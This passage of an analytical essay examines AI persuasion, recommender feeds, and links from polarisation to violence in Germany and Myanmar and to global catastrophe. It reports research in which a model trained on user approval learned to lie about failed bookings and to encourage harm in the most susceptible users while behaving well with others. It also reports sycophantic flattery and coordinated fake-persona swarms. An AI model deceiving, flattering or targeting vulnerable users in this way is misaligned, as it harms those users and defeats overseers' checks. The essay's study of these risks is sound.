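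### Better than champions, short of superintelligence

A second series of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000 for the most persuasive. Participants weren't told whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and the AI systems by 12.9.

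The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

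The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come mostly from making more claims in the same conversation, about 37 compared with 12 for the slowed version. This helps explain how a system can beat the best humans at a socially powerful task without being superintelligent, since making more claims doesn't require a deeper understanding of politics or a plan that extends beyond the chat. But the slowed version still matched coached champions, so speed isn't its only strength.

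AI also had the advantage when people made a small decision about real money. Canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with AI to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect on opinion, and neither group still had a detectable effect on donations.

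Repeated conversations might sustain an effect. Suppose that each conversation moves someone's opinion by 10 points and 40% of the change remains a month later. With one conversation a month, the rule from the previous section implies that her opinion will level off at about 17 points from where it started just after each conversation and about 7 points just before the next. It levels off because the loop gain is only 0.4. The shift would keep growing only if each conversation made her much more receptive to the next, or made her seek such conversations more often. The calculation assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

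### Models trained to please

In these experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade people. A model can also learn to influence people because its training rewards their approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on approval from simulated users. Two of them, Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, had earlier studied simulated feeds that shift users' preferences.

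The model learned to claim that a flight booking had succeeded when it had failed. In simulated therapy sessions, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who approved of such replies. In one version, only 2% of users were susceptible. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions that portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and it gave most other users sensible advice.

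Such behaviour is easy to miss. If 2 conversations in 100 are harmful, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Adding safety training improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Removing problematic conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues wrote the rules for when simulated users gave approval, so the experiment shows what training can do if some real users respond that way, but it doesn't measure how many do.

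Less than six months later, a milder form of the problem appeared in a public product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say the withdrawal only partly fixed the behaviour, because the incentives in training remain.

Competition for an audience can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated customers, voters and users chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winners and the audience's comments. Writers learn from likes in a similar way, but the model can go through thousands of rounds without a real reader. Another language model then checked the messages for harmful content.

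| Share of messages flagged for | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

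Nine of the ten rates rose. The "188.6% more disinformation" on social media reported in the abstract is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in one model, while the rate fell in the other. Most of the changes were small, and so were the gains from training. Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained version about 57.5% of the time. El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version 56% of the time. The study is fair evidence that training for approval tends to make messages somewhat worse, but weak evidence about how large the effect would be with real voters.

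### Flattery and belief

A flattering assistant could affect politics without trying to persuade anyone, just by continuing to agree with a user who already suspects that the other party cheats. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that assistants could harden people's beliefs in this way. They also write that recent concerns about filter bubbles "have been overstated", which is in tension with the 2019 account of feeds by Stuart Russell, one of the co-authors. They argue that assistants differ from feeds because assistants reply, adapt to one person and remember.

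According to the paper, this becomes a problem for society only if assistants replace sources that used to expose people to disagreement, long-term memory is widespread, and companies gain more from keeping users than from correcting them. The paper also describes how assistants could have the opposite effect, for example by putting an opponent's argument in terms the user finds convincing.

There is little evidence from studies of people. Li and colleagues summarise a 2026 experiment by Ibrahim and others, in which three weeks of talking to a sycophantic chatbot affected how people sought advice and made them less satisfied with real-world social interactions. They also describe a four-week trial by Fang and others, in which the kind of chatbot conversation people were assigned made no significant difference to the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may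 have used it more because they were already struggling. These results concern advice and wellbeing, not political beliefs. To learn whether flattery hardens political beliefs, researchers could randomly assign people agreeable or challenging assistants for several months, then measure how readily both groups change their minds when shown good evidence against their views.

### Coordinated personas

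A chatbot in a private conversation relies on argument, but a group of fake accounts can also make an opinion look popular. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of swarms of AI agents that pose as people, work together and adapt to the community they have joined. Older automated accounts were often easy to spot because they repeated the same text. A swarm could give each persona its own history and style, and have some personas disagree politely before they appear to be persuaded.

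A swarm could also mislead a ranking system. Suppose that 10,000 people see a post and 50 reply, a rate of 0.5%. If 200 of the swarm's personas also view it and reply, the rate rises to about 2.5%. Unless the platform detects the fake accounts, its model will learn that people want to argue about such posts and will show them to more real users. Those users' genuine replies would then keep the loop going without the swarm.

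So far this is mainly a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues say the ultimate impact is "not predetermined". *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of influence operations in Mali and Ethiopia, calls swarms a plausible near-future escalation and says their full capabilities are still emerging. It asks researchers to define observable signs of a swarm, such as persistence, coordination and division of tasks. Without them, a platform can't easily tell a swarm from a group of committed activists.

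### Messages from citizens to government

People influence governments by voting, protesting, writing to officials and commenting on proposed rules. Officials process this input, then make and explain decisions, and people respond again. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues treat this as a loop that AI could weaken in seven ways.

| Threat | What goes wrong | Could better-behaved models help? |
|---|---|---|
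| Narrowed opinion | People who write and think with similar models frame issues in similar ways | Partly, but current safety training contributes to it |
| Hardened beliefs | Assistants that agree and remember make views harder to revise | Partly, but training for user satisfaction contributes to it |
| Flooded agencies | Officials receive more submissions than they can read | No |
| Content that outruns checking | False or doubtful material spreads faster than anyone can verify it | Only with blatant deception |
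| Decisions nobody can audit | Officials can't establish why a system reached a decision | Partly, if its explanations become reliable |
| Imported values | A government that buys a model also gets its developer's values | No, since this happens when the model works as designed |
| Concentrated power | Governments and companies depend less on citizens' work and cooperation | No |

The range of opinion could narrow even as people's beliefs harden. Two neighbours might use the same stock phrases about immigration while becoming surer of opposite conclusions. In one experiment the paper cites, people who wrote with an opinionated model moved their own stated views towards the model's.

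Flooding has already happened without AI. After the 2020 election, American activists sent local election offices so many records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to take staff away from running elections. AI makes flooding easier, and each message can now be different and well argued. Many agencies are also legally required to process what they receive.

Suppose a consultation normally gets 2,000 comments and each takes ten minutes to read, which is about 330 hours of work. If a campaign adds 198,000 machine-written comments, reading all 200,000 would take about 17 working years. If the agency used a detector that catches 95% of the machine-written comments and wrongly rejects 5% of the genuine ones, it would shut out 100 citizens, and 84% of the remaining comments would still be machine-written.

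Even that calculation depends on a clear line between the two kinds of comment. But many citizens will use AI to help them write, and the comments in a flood can be polite, relevant and accurate. Making people pay or fill in complicated forms would deter some abuse but also favour organisations with money and lawyers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues prefer panels of randomly chosen citizens, and platforms where people vote on short statements and software picks out those supported by opposing groups. The platforms would still need a way to check that each participant is a real person.

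### Defences and limited attention

In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), written before chatbots were widely used, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, leaving society somewhat worse at reasoning together. He thought AI propaganda was unlikely to drive the world insane, but that even a small decline in shared reasoning would make it harder to notice and solve other problems, and could raise the risk of war or revolution.

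The forecast of gradual progress looks reasonable so far. In the 2025 experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised its persuasiveness by about 1.6 points. There is less evidence that defences are improving. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were largely unable to tell a chatbot's accurate claims from its inaccurate ones, and cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Platforms could still limit whom a persuasive system can reach by checking who opens an account.

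Lack of interest may be a stronger defence. Most people don't want to argue with a machine about subjects like rail policy, and making propaganda cheaper doesn't mean that anyone will read more of it. In the 2026 study, researchers paid participants for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants in the 2025 experiments could have left after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. That suggests people enjoy such conversations more than one might expect, although these people had signed up for a study.

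Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. A 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But a 2026 paper by Costello and others found that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. The effect on society therefore depends on what people ask chatbots to do, what companies train them to do and what people would otherwise have read.

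### From the laboratory to an election

In the best-known American example of AI interference in an election, automated calls imitating Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters in January 2024. The recorded message urged them to save their vote for November instead of voting in the primary. The number of calls shows how cheaply someone can reach voters with a fake voice, but not how many people stayed home.

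Experiments during elections come closer to measuring an effect on votes. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) summarises a study with more than 2,000 participants before the 2024 presidential election. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The study measured this change in attitude after a conversation that the researchers arranged, and many of those voters may still have voted for Trump.

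Suppose a campaign persuades 2% of the electorate to talk to its chatbot and moves each of them by 3.9 points. The average shift across the electorate is then 0.08 points. If the shift fades as quickly as GPT-4o's effect did in the 2025 experiments, about 0.03 points remain a month later. An even smaller shift could decide a very close election, particularly if the campaign reaches undecided voters in the right places, but its opponents can use chatbots too. Feeds, by contrast, reach a large part of the population but have small measured effects on each person.

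General-purpose assistants could combine the two. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a company that biased its assistant's answers would already have an audience. Opposing campaigns might not cancel out the bias, because many would depend on the same few companies for their own chatbots, and those companies could decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

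This kind of persuasion does not necessarily increase polarisation. A chatbot that moves Trump voters towards Harris brings the two sides slightly closer together, and if every assistant leaned the same way, the public might become more uniform. Polarisation would be more likely if people chose assistants that matched their politics, or if each assistant learned to agree with its user.

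## Whether polarisation leads to violence and the failure of democracy

People can intensely dislike their political opponents without attacking anyone or wanting to abolish elections. Violence and the failure of democracy are also separate outcomes. A country can suffer thousands of racist attacks while its courts and elections keep working, and an army can overthrow an elected government that most voters still support.

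### Attacks on refugees in Germany

Around a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016, and some Germans attacked them or their homes. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) examines whether Facebook contributed, using records of 3,335 incidents between January 2015 and February 2017. Two-thirds involved property damage, mostly to refugee homes, while 534 were assaults and 225 were arson.

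The researchers compared 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. To measure how much hostility was circulating on Facebook, they counted posts containing the word "refugee" on the page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. To measure local exposure, they counted the residents who had been active on that page. Their equation, slightly simplified, is

$$A_{mw} = \beta\,(U_m \times P_w) + \text{controls} + \mu_m + \tau_w + \varepsilon_{mw}$$

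Here $A_{mw}$ is the number of attacks per 10,000 asylum seekers in municipality $m$ and week $w$, $U_m$ is the number of AfD-page users per 10,000 residents, and $P_w$ is the number of refugee posts across Germany. The last three terms work as they do in the 3G equation, so $\mu_m$ removes lasting local differences and $\tau_w$ removes nationwide changes. A positive $\beta$ means that when refugee posts become more common, attacks rise more in places with more AfD-page users.

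When a week had about 123 more refugee posts than a quiet week, attacks rose more in municipalities with a larger share of AfD-page users. Between two municipalities one standard deviation apart in that share, the difference in the rise was equal to 35% of the average attack rate, or about 27% with all the researchers' control variables included. The AfD's share of the local vote did not predict a similar rise, so where the party's voters live probably doesn't fully explain the result. But people who comment on a party's page may be more committed than people who only vote for it, and they might react more strongly to the same news even without Facebook.

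### What the outages add

An internet outage cuts people off from Facebook without changing how extreme they are. Müller and Schwarz found 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe outage in a given week. Local activity on the AfD's Facebook page fell in those weeks, so people weren't fully replacing their home connections with their phones. The rate of attacks on refugees was 70% lower than average, and the usual link between posts about refugees and attacks on them disappeared.

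The 70% figure is very imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 28% to one of more than 100%, which is impossible. Attacks were also so rare that, if the affected municipalities were typical, only about two would normally have happened in all 313 cases combined, and there would be a 12% chance of none. Müller and Schwarz did check whether luck could explain their more detailed result, that outages weakened the link between posts and attacks most where AfD-page users were common. They assigned imaginary outages at random in 500 rounds, and 97% of those rounds gave a weaker result than the real outages.

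Eight outages that affected Facebook but not the rest of the internet provide a second test. The attack rate was about 40% lower in those weeks, but the outages were nationwide, so anything else unusual about those weeks could also have lowered it. A comparison between places is more convincing. When posts about refugees increased, attacks usually rose much more in places with many AfD-page users, but they did not during the outages. Repeating the analysis with randomly chosen weeks in place of the outage weeks gave a weaker result 95% of the time.

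The two kinds of outage are fairly good evidence that Facebook contributed to some attacks, but they don't show how many. Müller and Schwarz argue that social media helps existing hatred of refugees spread and may push some people to act on it, not that it creates this hatred from nothing.

### Nutella and other objections

An earlier draft received wide press coverage and a sceptical response from the economist Tyler Cowen in Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018). He criticised, among other things, the use of Nutella's German Facebook page to measure general Facebook use. The researchers had reasoned that Nutella appeals to people of all political views. Cowen pointed out that there were only 21,915 interactions with the page across 4,466 municipalities, or about five each. Carlo Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that the measure was only meant to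 give a sense of genuine Facebook use. The 2019 version uses the AfD page for its main results and Nutella as a secondary check.

Cowen also objected that one event could cause both posts and attacks. For example, both rose sharply after men sexually assaulted women in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015. The term $\tau_w$ removes the part of such a reaction that was the same everywhere, but not any additional reaction in far-right areas. The outages answer this objection better, because the news from Cologne would still have reached people through television and newspapers during an outage.

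The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Cowen quotes, noticed that the outage results don't fit the usual account of filter bubbles. If Facebook made people hateful over months or years, a few days without it shouldn't make them peaceful. Cowen suggested that if outages did reduce violence, it was more likely because they disrupted people who were using Facebook to organise attacks, as they might once have used the telephone.

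He also thought press reports had emphasised the wrong number. The New York Times reported that attacks increased by about 50% where Facebook use was one standard deviation above average. But the researchers had also told the newspaper that the effect accounted for a tenth of all anti-refugee violence. A tenth of 3,335 incidents over two years is about 330, a serious harm but far from national breakdown.

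### Fewer attacks without warmer attitudes

From January 2018, a German law threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to remove hateful posts promptly. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) found that after it took effect, refugee-related tweets by the users who had previously been most abusive became 19% less toxic, as scored by software. Anti-refugee incidents fell by 1% for each standard deviation of local exposure to the AfD's Facebook page.

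This is much smaller than the apparent effect of the outages, but the law removed only some posts, while an outage removes everything. The law's effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person. A survey that followed the same people over time found no sign that social media users had become friendlier towards refugees than non-users had. Jiménez Durán and colleagues conclude that the law worked partly by making attacks harder to coordinate, which supports Cowen's suggestion.

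Social media may therefore lead to violence without first increasing polarisation. A platform can help a few already hostile people find one another, even if everyone else's attitudes stay the same. Feed trials that measure average warmth towards a group would not detect this. A ranking system could contribute by suggesting extremist groups to the people most likely to join, but people could also organise an attack in a chronological group chat.

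### Myanmar before Facebook

Far worse violence took place in Myanmar in 2017, and Facebook's role in it is one of the main reasons people think a ranked feed can contribute to mass killing. But the persecution of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the country's west, began decades before Facebook existed. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018), military governments had ruled since 1962 and tied membership of the nation to a list of 135 "national races" that left out the Rohingya, most of whom became effectively stateless. The authorities also restricted where Rohingya could travel, whom they could marry and how many children they could have.

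In 2012 two waves of violence between Buddhists and Muslims killed at least 192 people and destroyed 8,614 houses, by the government's count. The UN investigators found that a nationalist party, radical monks and some officials had planned to provoke violence, and had spread hatred through publications, speeches, rallies and boycotts of Muslim shops. Members of the security forces stood by or took part. The investigators rejected the government's description of the violence as fighting between two communities. Most of the Rohingya and Buddhist residents they interviewed said that relations between the two groups had been good before the violence.

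None of this required a ranked feed. The army and its allies had the motive, the weapons and several channels for propaganda before Facebook became the main way people in Myanmar used the internet.

### What Facebook added

In July 2014 a viral Facebook post falsely accused two Muslim men of raping a Buddhist girl, and deadly riots followed in Mandalay, Myanmar, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022). The authorities temporarily blocked Facebook. At about that time, the company admitted that it had only one Burmese-speaking moderator for the country, based in Dublin. Activists repeatedly warned the company between 2012 and 2017, and some travelled to its headquarters in California to say that it risked contributing to a genocide.

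Amnesty International argues that Facebook not only failed to remove hateful posts, but that its systems promoted them because inflammatory posts got more engagement. For example, Facebook released stickers with a message of peace, which people could add to hateful posts in protest. An activist who worked on the campaign said that the algorithm counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and so showed the post to more people. Amnesty reports this as something activists noticed, and doesn't cite data on how far the posts spread.

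Leaked company documents support the general mechanism. Internal research from 2016 concluded that Facebook's recommendations made extremism worse, and a 2019 document named engagement ranking as a significant reason why hate speech flourished. However, these documents describe the platform in general, and several date from after the 2017 killings. Fortune (2022) reports that more than 70% of the views of one video of Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk from Myanmar, came from Facebook suggesting it to people who had just watched something else. Facebook had banned Wirathu in 2018, before those views, so this evidence also seems to date from after the killings.

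The evidence of what the army did on Facebook is stronger. UN investigators traced 43 Facebook pages to a single network with clear ties to the military, according to a statement published by Progressive Voice, a Myanmar rights group. The pages often shared administrators and carried thousands of hateful posts. Nicholas Koumjian, who heads the investigation, says the network was covert and spread hate speech systematically at the time of the 2017 attacks (Koumjian (2024), in *Reports on Myanmar military's anti-Rohingya hate speech campaign*). Min Aung Hlaing, the commander of the armed forces, also posted openly that the country had "no Rohingya race".

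From August 2017 the security forces killed thousands of Rohingya, burned hundreds of villages and drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. In 2018 Facebook removed the 43 pages and banned Min Aung Hlaing. It also admitted that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence, and said it had hired dozens more Burmese-speaking moderators. Rohingya groups have sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in Britain and the United States.

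### What remains unknown about Myanmar

Official descriptions of Facebook's role are strong but imprecise. In March 2018, the chair of the UN mission said social media had played a "determining role", according to Time. The mission's report later that year called its role in spreading hate speech "significant", as Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) notes. Neither description is an estimate of how many people would have died without Facebook, or with a chronological feed. The mission asked for an independent and thorough study of how far Facebook posts had led to violence. Amnesty did its study partly in response, but Meta said it couldn't provide information about the years before 2017 because of the lawsuits.

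Researchers could use the company's records of who saw which posts, and why, to measure how much hateful material ranking added to people's feeds, but not to determine what the army would have done without it. Soldiers carried out most of the killing in an organised campaign, which commanders could have ordered whether or not their troops had seen viral posts. The German outage method wouldn't work well here, because an internet failure in one town wouldn't stop an attack ordered from headquarters.

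Facebook may have had more influence on everyone else. *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2024) argues that most analyses look only at posts about the Rohingya, and neglect "in-group policing", in which people press members of their own side to support the violence. One of Amnesty's examples seems to fit this description, a post that accused a human rights defender of helping the UN investigators and called him a traitor. More than 1,000 people shared it, and some commenters called for his death. Posts like this could frighten people into silence, making it easier for an army to act, even if they persuaded nobody to hate the Rohingya more.

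On the available evidence, Facebook very likely made incitement spread further, and ranking probably contributed. That evidence falls well short of showing that ranking caused the atrocities.

### Ethiopia

In Ethiopia, too, Facebook's role in the violence is hard to separate from that of the war. Fighting between the federal government and forces from the Tigray region began in November 2020, and all sides had their own fighters and propaganda. In a lawsuit in Kenya, where a contractor moderated content for Facebook, Ethiopian plaintiffs accuse Meta of promoting posts that incited violence and of employing too few moderators who understood Ethiopian languages. Gunmen killed one plaintiff's father, a chemistry professor, in 2021 after Facebook posts had named and threatened him.

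In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it had jurisdiction to hear the case, but it did not decide whether Facebook's ranking contributed to the killing. The professor's case may still be easier to investigate than a war, because it concerns particular posts about one man. Investigators could use company records to find out how many people saw those posts through recommendations, and might be able to tell from police evidence whether the killers were among them.

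### Which comes first, polarisation or democratic decline?

The political scientist Jennifer McCoy and her colleagues compared countries where politics has split into two hostile camps, and found that severe polarisation is associated with democratic decline, though some countries have managed to depolarise. The association alone doesn't show which came first. Polarised voters may tolerate a leader who attacks the courts, but a leader who wants to weaken the courts also has a reason to polarise voters. An economic crisis could also cause both polarisation and democratic decline.

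Many such comparisons use data from V-Dem, a research project that asks country experts to rate both political polarisation and the health of democracy. An expert who thinks a government has become authoritarian may also rate the country's politics as more polarised, which would strengthen the association even if neither had caused the other.

In Myanmar, the rulers did much to increase public hostility. The UN investigators found that the army had used the violence in Rakhine State, where most Rohingya lived, to present itself as the protector of a threatened nation, and had become more popular with the Buddhist majority. The army also had power that didn't depend on popularity, because the 2008 constitution gave it a quarter of the seats in parliament, three important ministries and a veto over constitutional change. Facebook had banned the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, more than two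 years before he overthrew the civilian government in February 2021.

Feeds could still contribute to democratic decline if they reward politicians for hostility. But not every political upset is a failure of democracy. Guriev and colleagues found that the spread of mobile internet in Europe reduced the vote for governing parties and helped populists. Elections are meant to let voters remove a government they no longer trust. The danger to democracy begins if the winners stop the next election from being fair or the losers refuse to leave office.

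### Does hostility weaken support for democratic rules?

People who hate the other party might care less about treating it fairly, but their hatred could affect elections even if they don't. Suppose a voter rates her own candidate at 70 out of 100 and the opponent at 50, and takes 30 points off any candidate who threatens to ignore an election result. If her candidate makes that threat, his rating falls to 40 and she votes for the opponent. If she disliked the other party more and rated the opponent at only 20, she would stay with her own candidate, although she disapproved of the threat just as much.

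David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood tested this kind of reasoning by experimentally changing how people felt about the other party. This did not change people's support for democratic norms or their willingness to hold politicians to account, which the example depends on. Jan Voelkel and colleagues found similar results about norms in large trials. Making people like their opponents more therefore does not reliably make them more democratic.

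The six-month feed trial by Stray and colleagues adds only a little evidence. Support for partisan violence did not change significantly, but affective polarisation fell too little for this result to show much about whether polarisation affects that support. If closing the entire 56-point gap in Americans' feelings towards the two parties reduced support for violence by 5 percentage points, narrowing the gap by 1.5 points would reduce it by only about 0.13 percentage points. A trial of that size would be very unlikely to detect such a small change.

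A more serious objection is that the experiments change feelings only briefly, while voters in a polarised country may spend decades learning to see the other party as a threat, and their leaders and newspapers change over that time too. Someone who feels slightly warmer towards her opponents for a week still has the same reasons to fear losing an election. The experiments show that hostility has little immediate effect on democratic attitudes, but they can't rule out a slower effect.

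Surveys of ordinary voters may also miss the people who matter most, because overturning an election takes cooperation from officials, judges or armed men. If online hostility drove moderate officials to resign and brought loyalists into their jobs, democracy could weaken without any change in the average voter's answers. A small number of people could account for most of the effect, as they could in Germany, where attacks fell without any measurable change in attitudes.

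These results weaken the fourth link in the argument about catastrophe. Even if feeds make people dislike one another more, they may not make people less committed to democracy. Feeds could still damage institutions in other ways, such as by helping extremists to organise or by spreading a false claim that an election was stolen. Changes in affective polarisation would be a poor measure of either.

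### Where online hostility is most dangerous

In both Myanmar and Ethiopia, armed conflict was already under way or had a long history, government forces took part in it, and the platform has been accused of having too few people who could read local languages. Germany had none of these problems to the same degree. A hateful post is much more dangerous where the police may join the attackers. In Myanmar in 2012, witnesses described security forces using gunfire to stop people from putting out burning houses. In Germany, more than half of the reports of attacks that Müller and Schwarz used came from the police and from government answers to parliament.

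These cases can't show how likely violence is in other countries, because researchers chose to study them after violence had occurred there. Many countries with weak institutions, old ethnic conflicts and engagement-ranked feeds have not had mass killings. To estimate how much feeds raise the risk, researchers would have to compare those countries with countries that have, and account for how each government and army behaved.

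The comparison suggests looking first at countries where an army already treats a minority as an enemy. A small increase in incitement there may be more dangerous than a large rise in affective polarisation in Germany or the United States. American feed trials are a poor guide to such countries. A platform can add moderators who understand local languages before it is known how much harm its ranking does. In Myanmar, most of these moderators were added after the Rohingya had fled.

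## From a destabilised society to a global catastrophe

During the mass killings in Myanmar, life in most of the world carried on as before. A global catastrophe is far larger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that affects about 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people today.

National breakdown could lead directly to catastrophe, for instance through nuclear war. But most of the accounts below describe a slower process, in which AI weakens a society and a later shock causes most of the damage.

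### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes two causal pathways. On the decisive pathway, an abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or permanently reduces its potential. Her main example is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligence told to make paperclips. It takes over computers, factories and power supplies, and each gain makes it better at acquiring more.

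The other pathway is accumulative, the slow build-up of harms introduced earlier. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis rests on five premises:

1. Many different AI systems cause local disruptions, none of which threatens humanity by itself.
2. Each disruption spreads through some parts of society, such as banking or elections, but not all of them.
3. Disruptions from different systems make one another worse.
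4. Society gradually loses its ability to correct itself.
5. A further shock, possibly a modest one, then sets off failures that spread from system to system and end in irreversible collapse.

The first premise is easy to accept. Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI caused harm or nearly did. The third and fourth need much more support, because societies also learn from harm. A bank that survived one cyberattack may be better prepared for the next, and people who have fallen for a faked video may check the next video they see.

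Kasirzadeh compares the build-up of social harms from AI to that of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly. The comparison explains the idea well but doesn't show that social harms behave this way. Scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and add together emissions from different countries, but a lost job, a leaked medical record and a divisive election have no common unit, and nobody knows whether their effects accumulate.

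The fifth premise makes the risk existential. Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version, in which the accumulated harm leads to a catastrophe that humanity could survive and recover from. That version needs only the first four premises and a very bad shock.

### The 2040 scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment called the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, all of these have become severe by 2040.

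| Part of the scenario | Conditions in 2040 | Role of feeds and AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Fake content and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | Central |
| Insecurity | Hijacked household devices attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens | Small, mainly through fake messages and records |
| Surveillance and distrust | Democracies watch their citizens much as autocracies do | Small |
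| Economy | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of wealth | None |
| Rights | People censor themselves, and AI systems single out some groups for scrutiny | Small |

An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Financial markets collapse and people riot. Years of disinformation have divided the public, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

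Recommendation and manipulation contribute only modestly to the catastrophe. Even if feeds didn't manipulate people, the attack would still cut the power, the markets would crash and the unemployed would be out of work. People might cooperate better during the blackout, which would improve the chances of recovery. If manipulation were the only one of the five problems, countries in 2040 would be bitterly divided, but they would still have jobs and working power stations.

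The evidence for the manipulation itself is also weaker than the scenario suggests. Kasirzadeh writes that AI assistants built into recommender systems could keep up constant pressure while adapting to each person. One of the two papers she cites for this, her own study with Evans, used simulated users. The experiments on real people described earlier found small effects from feeds and larger effects from chatbots, most of which faded within months.

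The other strands need AI far more capable than a ranking system. In the scenario, AI does 40% of the jobs people used to do, maintains itself and helps people with little expertise make biological weapons. This fits the claim that AI below superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, but gives little support to the claim that feeds could cause one.

A story this detailed can also seem more likely than it is. All five conditions have to arise even before the attack on the grids. But this is only one of many ways harms could accumulate, so the general hypothesis is not as unlikely as this scenario.

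### Feeds as a risk factor

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes the more modest claim that current AI is a risk factor, a concept from the philosopher Toby Ord. The usual example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which might not itself threaten humanity's survival but could push governments to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones.

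On their account, recommender systems contribute to polarisation and misinformation, which worsen several dangers at once. Polarised legislators refuse to compromise, so they fail to pass laws that would reduce the risk of a pandemic or runaway climate change. During a pandemic, people who distrust the authorities ignore quarantines and refuse vaccines. Hostile states can make both problems worse by spreading disinformation.

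Suppose that a dangerous epidemic has a 10% chance of starting in any decade, and that once it starts it has a 10% chance of becoming a global catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then 1% per decade. If distrust weakens the response enough to raise the second figure from 10% to 12%, the chance of catastrophe rises to 1.2%, an increase of a fifth. If a global catastrophe affects at least 800 million people, the extra 0.2 percentage points would mean an average of at least 1.6 million more people affected per decade. Over a century, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would rise from 9.6% to 11.4%.

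A small loss of trust could have such an effect if a society is close to a threshold. For example, suppose each person infected with a disease would pass it to five others if nobody were immune. If 81% of people accept a perfectly effective vaccine, each case leads to an average of 0.95 new ones, and the outbreak dies out. If acceptance falls by 2.5 points, to 78.5%, each case leads to about 1.08 new ones, and the outbreak grows. If 90% had accepted the vaccine at first, the outbreak would still have died out after the same fall.

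The 2.5 points are the average loss of confidence in government that Guriev and colleagues attributed to a decade of expanding 3G coverage. The example makes the unlikely assumptions that feeds caused all of that loss and that everyone who lost confidence would refuse the vaccine. Still, an effect that looks harmless in an ordinary year could matter in an emergency.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's case for the first steps looks weaker now than in 2022. It relied partly on filter bubbles and on Russell's claim that feeds make users more predictable, and the newer studies described earlier give little support to either.

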